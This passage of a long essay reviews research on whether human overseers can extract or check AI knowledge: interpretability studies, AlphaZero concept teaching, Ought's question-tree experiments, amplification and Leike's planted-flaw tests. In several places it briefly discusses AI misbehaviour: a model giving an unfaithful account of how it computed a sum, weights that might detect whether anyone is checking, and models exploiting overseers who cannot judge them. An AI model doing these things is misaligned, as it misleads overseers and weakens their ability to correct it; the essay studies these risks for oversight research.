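Training both stages together raised the figure to about 80%, but this makes the attributes less trustworthy as an explanation. The first stage gives each attribute a score, and joint training can encode extra information in small differences between scores. For example, a score of 0.83 for black wings might come to mean "probably a crow", while 0.81 means "probably a raven". A person reading the list would see black wings in both cases and would not know why the system gave different answers.

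Birdwatchers had also spent a long time working out which attributes distinguish species, but nobody had a comparable list of attributes for telling a man's retina from a woman's.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can pass on knowledge without describing it. Chess players often learn from examples, and researchers used them to teach people things that AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself.

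AlphaZero was trained without human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts correspond closely to patterns in the network's internal activity. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for patterns with no human counterpart.

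They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. What separates the two versions must be something AlphaZero learned late in training, so it is less likely to be elementary. In each position, AlphaZero's search compares many lines of play. The researchers took the line it preferred and some worse ones, and recorded the network's activity at each step as a long list of numbers, z. They represented a concept as another list, v, such that

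v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step they compared, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a worse one. The product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition means that the preferred line always has at least as much of it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Many lists can satisfy these conditions, and the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero.

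This method produces many candidates that are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They trained the earlier version on examples of the concept, tested it on new ones, and compared the result with that of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

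The other filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from AlphaZero's patterns of activity when processing its own games, and again from its patterns when processing human games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's own games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

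Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles. No one named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
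| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving nearly half, where solving a puzzle means choosing AlphaZero's move. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right, since only four grandmasters took part and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and so looked harder for strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely with players who are always searching for hidden ideas. They could have tested it by showing some grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student program.

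One puzzle shows which part of this knowledge is hard to describe. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance justifies the apparently wasted move because it weakens Black's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen and still come out ahead. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose.

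Any chess player can follow that explanation. It is much harder to explain what this plan has in common with the other puzzles for the same concept. The researchers suggest that the concept uses the opponent's tactical weaknesses to gain a long-term advantage, but admit their description may not capture it. The grandmaster who worked on this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

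So knowledge can reach people even if nobody can state it, and a grandmaster at a node of the tree could use it. But the players had to see whole positions, which they couldn't do in the version of the tree that shows each person only small pieces. The method also needed full access to AlphaZero and some of the best players in the world, who still missed more than half of the puzzles after their lesson.

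### Tracing a language model's answer

Language models have learned about far more than chess, and people can't test a formula by playing it against them. Researchers therefore usually explain how a model handles a single prompt.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches its answers to particular prompts. They trained a substitute for the parts of the model that are hardest to read. It consists of features that are usually inactive, and researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, a program draws a graph of the features that led to the answer. The researchers test the graph by changing the corresponding activity in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as expected from the graph.

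When the model adds 36 and 59, for instance, one path in the graph estimates the size of the sum, while another works out that its last digit must be 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. That method works, and an overseer would have no reason to doubt the explanation, but it isn't how the model found the answer.

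The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This doesn't mean they had explained a quarter of what the model knows, because they chose the prompts, mostly short ones, and even a successful graph leaves out part of the calculation.

A substitute for part of a network's activity can also lose much of the network's ability. OpenAI's *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* (2024) describes a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Nobody had labelled all 16 million features, so people could have explained even less of GPT-4's ability than the autoencoder preserved.

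*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that descriptions of a language model's activity in terms of its own neurons are as sparse as those from autoencoders. It traces circuits directly through the neurons, which avoids the errors that come from an autoencoder's reconstruction. Someone still has to work out what each neuron responds to before a short list of neurons counts as an explanation.

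Instead of using graphs, some researchers train a language model to describe another model's activity in sentences. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained one to answer questions about such activity, using cases where they knew what instructions the other model had received. The answers are easy to read, but it is hard to know whether to trust them on other questions. As with the reporter in ARC's vault, good answers in training don't prove that the trained model reports what the activity represents.

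### Models with most of their weights removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models to be easier to understand from the start. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to very few others.

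The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it with everything else fixed at its average activity. The part had to keep the error below a set level, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. These parts had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those found in ordinary, dense models that predict code equally well. Disabling just these parts badly damaged performance on the tasks, so the models did depend on them.

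One task is to end a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron responds to both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where its sign determines which mark the model outputs. The circuit has nine connections, but its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so this explanation doesn't cover what the other 32 do.

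Another task is to close a list of numbers with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. From this, the researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. If a text has two opening brackets among its first 10 symbols, the average is 0.2, but it falls to 0.02 by the 100th symbol if the list continues that long. The model made the predicted mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

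An overseer needs this kind of knowledge. Someone who understood the circuit could predict that the model would fail on long lists, which its success on short lists alone would give no reason to expect.

The explained part is still small. Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose those three because they looked simple. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers doubt that such models will ever match the most capable systems. So far, the researchers have had trouble keeping the models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

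### When does a description count?

The three circuits explain particular tasks, but a weight that helps with quotation marks may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tried to describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model handles.

Researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large text the model's predictions changed most. From those places, a language model generated up to 100 descriptions, each a short program that returns "yes" or "no" for any position in a text. Zeroing one weight, for example, mostly changed predictions around words for speech such as "called" and "shouted".

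To test a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the description returned "yes". If L₀ is the original model's average error, L₁ the error without the weight, and L₂ the error with the weight partly restored, then

recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

Suppose removing the weight raises the error from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only after quotation marks lowers the error to 2.006. Recovery is then 0.4. The description may fit every example that anyone looked at, because those were the places where the weight mattered most. But the other 60% of the weight's effect comes from many places where it matters only a little, and a model that followed the description would lose that part.

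A description that returns "yes" everywhere would get a perfect recovery but explain nothing, so the researchers rejected any description that applied to more than half of the text. They also restored the weight only where the description returned "no", which had to recover at most a quarter of the effect. A description that met both conditions passed if its own recovery was at least 0.75.

The researchers then tested the winning descriptions on text they had not used to choose them. In the strictest test, they used ten more samples and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high enough.

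| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages leave out the weights that are zero. For Pythia-70m, only about one in 30 of the descriptions that seemed to work passed the strictest test. A program that picks the best of 100 descriptions will often find one that fits the available text by chance. Imitative generalisation, the search for a readable text that explains the data, would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

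The share also depends on which weights are counted. Many have almost no effect on the model, so failing to describe them matters little. Among the sparse models' most influential weights, about a quarter passed the strictest test. But a weight passes if the description covers the cases where the weight matters, even if nobody can say what it does there or why that helps.

### Is the unexplained part the valuable part?

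An optimist can argue that the explained share is low because the work has only begun, and that nothing in these studies suggests a limit on how far it can rise. Gao and colleagues spent about three days explaining their circuits, and the grandmasters saw four examples of each concept. Language models can now write and test descriptions for thousands of weights without human help. Gao and colleagues also found that making a sparse model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it both more capable and easier to understand.

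Pessimists reply that researchers have mostly explained things people already had words for, such as curves, quotation marks and brackets. Chess is the main exception to the complaint about effort. Experts worked on Stockfish's formula for years and could test immediately whether a change helped, yet a small network overtook it within weeks. The knowledge they hadn't managed to write down was worth more than 200 Elo points.

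The unexplained part of a network's knowledge could be valuable even if it contains no deep insight. For example, a network might use 1,000 independent cues in a photograph, each of which makes one answer only 1% more likely relative to the other. Each cue would be easy enough to describe, but hardly worth describing on its own. If all the cues point the same way, the odds are 1.01^1000, or about 21,000 to 1. Someone who has learned to recognise 100 of them gets odds of only 2.7 to 1, and someone who has learned 500 gets about 145 to 1.

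This fits the results for dense models, where hardly any single weight has a large effect and almost no description holds up when tested. It would also explain why the retinal features that people could name left most of the network's performance unexplained. But it is a guess about the unexplained part. It suggests that the obstacle is the amount of work, since a large enough tree of people could learn 1,000 cues if somebody found them all.

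An overseer also can't tell from the share explained whether the missing part matters for safety. Most of the unexplained weights in a language model might only help with grammar, and the overseer could do without those because it needs the model's facts, not an account of every weight. Or people might explain 99% of the weights and miss the few that detect whether anyone is checking the model's work. None of these studies identified which facts had been left out, which is hard to do without already knowing them.

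Developers also have to want explanations enough to give up some performance for them. Stockfish's developers had a readable formula and deleted it because it no longer helped the engine win games. Gao and colleagues hope to avoid this choice by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with connections at every layer that translate one model's activity into the other's. People could then study the sparse model and use the dense one. The results are preliminary, though, and any knowledge lost in translation would remain only in the dense model.

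## 2018 to 2026: Experiments with real question trees

Researchers need a long time to put even a small part of a network's knowledge into words. A question tree wouldn't need this knowledge put into words if its members found equally good answers in their own way, so it matters how well real trees work. Very few people had tried to build one when Christiano proposed in 2018 to settle part of his dispute with Yudkowsky by experiment. Ought began trying that autumn.

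### Ten minutes per programmer

From September to November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to solve mathematical programming problems in relay. One of the easier problems was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work. Goldhaber and Evans explain in *solving math problems by relay* that a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

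The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, over 288 turns, an average of 72 minutes per problem. That would often be enough for one person, but the players spread their time unevenly. Fifteen of the relays had no more than five people, so some of the failures show only that a relay stopped early.

The 41 players in the longest relay, which didn't stop early, spent nearly seven hours on one problem and made substantial progress. But one line of their code was wrong, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. The program had grown so large and complicated that it was hard to find the mistake in ten minutes.

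One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug is rarely self-contained, because it often requires understanding both the problem and the code. Yudkowsky had described a more extreme case, in which a worker who lives for one day inherits a note that takes three weeks to understand.

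Goldhaber and Evans concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person, although they hadn't compared the two rigorously. Goldhaber later added that the experiment provided little evidence about the larger question, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the failures. The relay also differed from HCH because it was a chain, not a tree, and everyone in it could read the original problem, whereas most people in HCH would see only a subquestion.

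### A tree that grew for two months

Ought also built software for real trees, in which each person saw only their own subquestion. Any task complex enough to be interesting required an extremely large tree. To save work, Ought (2018) let "oracles", people with full information and no time limit, answer the subquestions that seemed least likely to cause trouble.

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to produce answers to asking them to judge answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that judging is often easier. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to pass off a false one. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question went to a new judge, who chose between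 the experts' answers in the same way.

One of these trees ran for more than two months without reaching a verdict. By then it had 42 subquestions, and 22 people had worked on 195 assignments. Even the tree of 11,111 people would be small compared with HCH. Ought changed the rules so that the experts followed a single path through the tree, as in debate.

Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method works reliably. It had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies suited only this game's rules and the music reviews. Ought decided that a few people would have to work on strategies full time. This weakens the hope that ordinary people will split up questions well if they are simply given a tree to work in.

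### Judging a film review from fragments

Ought's next experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), used much smaller trees. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. At least four judges who had not read the review then evaluated each step. Some saw a smaller claim with its quotations, while others saw the main claim and had to assume that the smaller ones were true. The main claim was accepted only if every step passed.

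Ought analysed 2,722 judgments. It combined the judgments on each step using two adjustable settings. To keep the number of accepted false claims low, it chose these settings after seeing the data. The table gives the results with these settings.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
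| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The full tree accepted only one false claim, the kind of error an overseer most wants to avoid, but it also rejected more than half of the true claims. With two other pairs of settings, it was right 59% and 55% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought called the method brittle because judges disagreed so much about the same step, and said its data don't show the deeper tree is better than the shallower one.

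The mistakes are more informative than the averages. In one review, the critic spends a paragraph describing how Ruth, a decent woman, puts up with repeated indignities until she snaps. Anyone who reads the whole paragraph can tell that the critic likes the film, but no single sentence reveals much about its quality. Another review calls a group of activists "kids" and "brats", and a false claim that they are in high school looked right to judges who saw those words. The evidence against the claim was scattered through the review, and a rebuttal was limited to 200 characters.

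So a tree can lose knowledge that each of its members would have had after reading the whole page. Splitting the task caused the loss here, since no neural network was involved and the judges could understand film reviews. Ought expected larger trees to do better on such cases. Wei Dai later commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that he didn't find the results very conclusive and couldn't find any further ones.

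### A trained tree with a program at the top

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the whole training procedure, both amplification and distillation, on five tasks that a computer program can split up. One task uses a table that assigns −1, 0 or 1 to each string of six binary digits. A network has to add up the values of all the strings that match a pattern such as 0??1??, where each question mark can stand for either digit. The program replaces the first question mark with 0 and then with 1, asks the network for the two sums and adds them.

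At first the network answers at random. But a pattern with one question mark covers only two strings, and the program can look up both values itself, so the network soon receives correct answers to learn from. Its answers for these patterns then help with patterns that have two question marks, and so on up to the pattern with six, which covers all 64 strings. The other tasks include finding the distance between two points in a graph of 64 points.

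For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained similar networks directly on correct answers. The networks trained by amplification learned every task with at worst a modest slowdown, although they needed about twice as much computing per question. Direct training required tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification required between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of the splitting program, because a second network learned to imitate the program and then replaced it. This is encouraging for tasks where people can explain how to split the task but can't supply the answers.

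The experiment doesn't test whether people can explain this, because a hand-written program took the person's place. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results provide no evidence on whether people can split interesting real tasks. In all five tasks, the splitting rule and a few looked-up facts are enough to determine the answer, but nobody has such a rule for telling a man's retina from a woman's.

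The trained network also doesn't have to work like the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect that it may learn heuristics that treat a problem as a whole, which can be much more efficient than solving the parts separately, so it may acquire opaque knowledge that the tree doesn't have. But its training answers still come from the tree, so this knowledge mainly helps it reach the tree's answers faster. If the tree can't correctly identify what a photograph shows, the network has no correct answer to learn from.

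### Language models as nodes

Language models made it much easier to fill a tree. In 2019, Ought built a system around GPT-2 that split questions, looked up the parts on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of a standard set of complex questions correctly. Models have improved so much since then that it is now more useful to compare a model that uses a tree with the same model without one.

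Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, using nine models and 1,433 questions that each require several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. They checked by hand that every question had been split correctly, so a wrong answer can't result from a bad split. Each model answered every question directly, then with the list of subquestions in the prompt, and then through separate calls that each contained only one subquestion. The table shows accuracy on two of the six sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue.

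| Model | Questions | Direct | With the list | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | FRAMES | 26.6% | 39.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 70B | MuSiQue | 24.5% | 34.1% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | FRAMES | 71.7% | 72.0% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MuSiQue | 47.5% | 52.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | FRAMES | 72.4% | 72.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | MuSiQue | 53.9% | 54.3% | 46.1% |

Llama, the weakest of the three, gained a lot from either kind of splitting. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the stronger models have already learned to do the necessary steps internally, so the list adds little.

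The last two columns, the most relevant to the tree, compare two versions that follow the same correct plan. Gemini and GPT-5.1 scored six to eight percentage points lower when separate calls handled the parts. A call given only "In what city was this person born?" can't use the original question to detect that an earlier call picked the wrong person of that name. But the version with the list also included some worked examples, so separating the calls may not explain the whole difference.

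Splitting a question can still help a model use knowledge it already has, though it can't supply a fact the model never learned. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) studies two-step questions in several languages. Some models got the final answer wrong even though they could answer both subquestions, and asking the subquestions explicitly helped.

### One thinker or several, at equal cost

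A tree usually uses more computing than a single answer, and that may be the only reason it does better. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a model working alone with several multi-agent systems given the same thinking budget, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). With 500 tokens, averaged over four models and two sets of questions, a model working alone was right 39.0% of the time, a debate 38.0%, and a chain of workers 37.6%. The design closest to a question tree, which splits the question into parallel subtasks, was right 34.2% of the time.

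Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception to the averages on FRAMES, where it scored 60.0% by itself and 66.0% as a chain. Tran and Kiela warn that the budget setting doesn't control Gemini models well, and that several short calls produce more visible thinking than one long call with the same nominal budget. At 100 tokens, most of the multi-agent designs also scored higher on average, but the models hardly reasoned with so small a budget.

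Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a loss. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single model can see, and M the messages that agents pass on after reading C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the text they summarise. In Ought's experiment, C would be the whole film review and M a few quotations.

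But this inequality doesn't account for the work of extracting information. The number 1,761,669 already determines its factors, so a helper who sends "351 × 5,019" adds no information in this sense, but still helps someone who would otherwise have to find the factors. The inequality therefore shows only that a perfect reader of C would have no use for a tree. Tran and Kiela expect trees to become competitive when the single model reads its material badly.

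### Texts too long for one reader

Models read long texts poorly. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) presents a system that keeps a long prompt outside the model. The model writes code to search the text, calls itself on the parts it selects, and revises its approach as results come in. According to *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026), this system still performed well on texts of a million tokens, while models that read everything at once did much worse at that length than on shorter texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a result in which recursive use of the small model GPT-5-mini beat the full GPT-5 on difficult long texts and cost less per question.

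These gains fit with the losses on short questions. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of mistake: those a model makes because the text is long, those that arise because related facts end up in different parts, and those that arise because the final step combines the parts badly. The number of mistakes of the first kind can grow faster than the length of the text. For example, suppose it grows with the square of the number of pages. Reading 100 pages at once then produces 100² = 10,000 units of error, but reading ten parts of ten pages produces only 10 × 10² = 1,000. Splitting is worthwhile if the other two kinds of mistake add less than 9,000 units.

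A tree can also need very little memory per node. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) studies models that call themselves, keep the answer from each call and discard the reasoning. It proves that the length of the computation they can perform grows exponentially with the space available to each call. For example, a model could work through the tree of 11,111 questions one branch at a time, storing at most one path of five unfinished questions. The proof covers what such models can represent, but doesn't guarantee that they will learn good ways to split a problem.

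### Finding the right pieces

Splitting questions well is a separate skill from answering them, as Dai had argued. *The Structure-Content Trade-off in Knowledge Graph Retrieval* (2025) describes a test in which one small model did all the answering while models of different sizes split the questions. The system was right 49.2% of the time with a splitter of 7 billion weights, 49.9% with 14 billion and 54.9% with 32 billion. The largest splitter wrote clearly better subquestions, although nobody had told it what the smaller ones were doing wrong. So even splitting the questions in such a tree depends on knowledge learned by gradient descent.

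Using more subquestions can reduce accuracy. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) describes a model that scores other models' outputs using subquestions about them. On 200 test cases, its average error was 0.083 with up to ten subquestions, 0.039 with 11 to 20, and 0.072 with 21 to 30. Long lists contained repeated questions, which gave one requirement too much weight, and questions about things nobody had asked for.

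Leaving out a subquestion may do more harm than adding an extra one. In *From Query to Logic* (2025), plans with one subquestion too few scored 0.408 on a scale from 0 to 1, plans with exactly the expected number scored 0.479, and plans with one extra scored 0.686. But the system chose how many subquestions to write, so it may have added extra ones to easier questions.

When people do know the right pieces, a tree can be extremely reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER (2025), a system that splits a task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors at each one. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has practically no chance of finishing a million steps without a mistake. If nine independent calls vote on every step, the chance that the vote gives a wrong answer anywhere in the task is about 1%. The 41 programmers in the relay had no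 such check on the line with the bug.

Voting works only if the model calls make different mistakes, and MAKER discards outputs whose form suggests they might share one. Neither step can remove a mistake that results from a gap in knowledge common to all the calls.

### Passing on what worked

People can pass some knowledge from experience down a chain even if nobody in it understands that knowledge. Goldhaber points to *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, an experiment in which people's strategies for using a tool kept improving even though each person could pass only limited information to the next. But when people passed on a theory of why the tool worked, the next person sometimes did worse, perhaps because the theory led them to stop experimenting too soon.

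This result partly supports the tree, because a chain of people accumulated knowledge that none of them could explain. However, the chain learned by trial and error on a real tool, and the explanations, which Christiano's overseer needs, could hinder that learning.

Written hints can have a similar effect on models. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model learned to break mathematics problems into subquestions, and adding these hints to the prompt improved another model's scores. But a model that received hints throughout its training came to depend on them, explored less and stopped improving. Training worked better when the model received hints only on sufficiently hard problems and otherwise learned from its own attempts. In this case, written advice was most useful as a supplement to learning by gradient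 descent.

### How far can a weaker judge reach?

An overseer doesn't have to match a model's answers if it can find the faults in them. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), the alignment researcher Jan Leike recommended measuring this ability by planting a subtle flaw in a copy of a model's answer. Researchers show each judge either the original or the flawed copy, with or without help from an AI assistant, and count how often the judge finds the flaw. They know the right verdict because they planted the flaw, even if the task is too hard for them to grade.

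Leike's team had used a version of this test on summaries. People who could read a model's criticisms found more flaws than people who couldn't, both in summaries with planted flaws and in ordinary ones written by people or by AI. Leike described the effect as still fairly subtle. Elasky and colleagues later found that debate helps only a judge who is already capable enough, which also suggests that assistance can't make up for an arbitrarily weak judge.

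The test covers only flaws that a person or a model can insert on purpose, which leaves out flaws that nobody else knows how to look for. An audience member also pointed out that judges might learn to detect tampering without understanding the flaw.

For harder tasks, Leike imagined a ladder of assistants. People check an assistant that finds bugs in programs, then use it to check a model that writes whole programs, which they couldn't check alone. That model can then assist with something harder still. The ladder is a question tree built from the bottom up. Leike thought it had an obvious difficulty, which is that people on the higher levels can no longer tell directly when to trust the assistant, and a model that detects this could exploit it. He guessed that human institutions already judge less well at higher levels, and gave economic policy as an example.

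Trees may be more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for giving answers. In the study by Madhwal and colleagues, a model's direct answer was much more likely to be wrong if it disagreed with the answer from the subquestions, and this disagreement predicted errors better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty. The signal was strongest for the models that no longer gained accuracy from splitting questions. People can use it too, since *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) cites experiments in which asking a model subquestions helped users judge when it was right. But if the model makes the same mistake both times, its answers will agree.

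### People and models as nodes

These successes don't show that a tree of unaided people would do as well. A person answering a subquestion has only human knowledge, while a language model has already learned from far more text than anyone could read, and much of what it learned is opaque. If the retinal network answered one of the subquestions, the tree could tell male from female eyes, but that ability would come entirely from the network. Madhwal and colleagues compared a tree with a single copy of the same model, which shows what the splitting adds but not how well the tree would do without the model's knowledge.

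The poor results with people don't show that HCH would fail, because Ought's groups were tiny and inexperienced, while HCH has no limit on its size. But the film reviews suggest that some failures come from how little each person can see, and adding more people with the same limit wouldn't necessarily help.

Developers who need a working overseer may not care about this distinction. A tree built from copies of a model starts with the same opaque knowledge as the model it has to supervise, which could close much of the gap that worried Dai. But using copies also changes what developers can guarantee about the tree's answers. In Christiano's plan, the helpers learn only from people working with earlier helpers, so their answers ultimately come from human judgment. A language model's answers come largely from training that no person supervised in this way. If the model has learned to give answers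 that merely look right, every node may do so, and the final answer will combine them.
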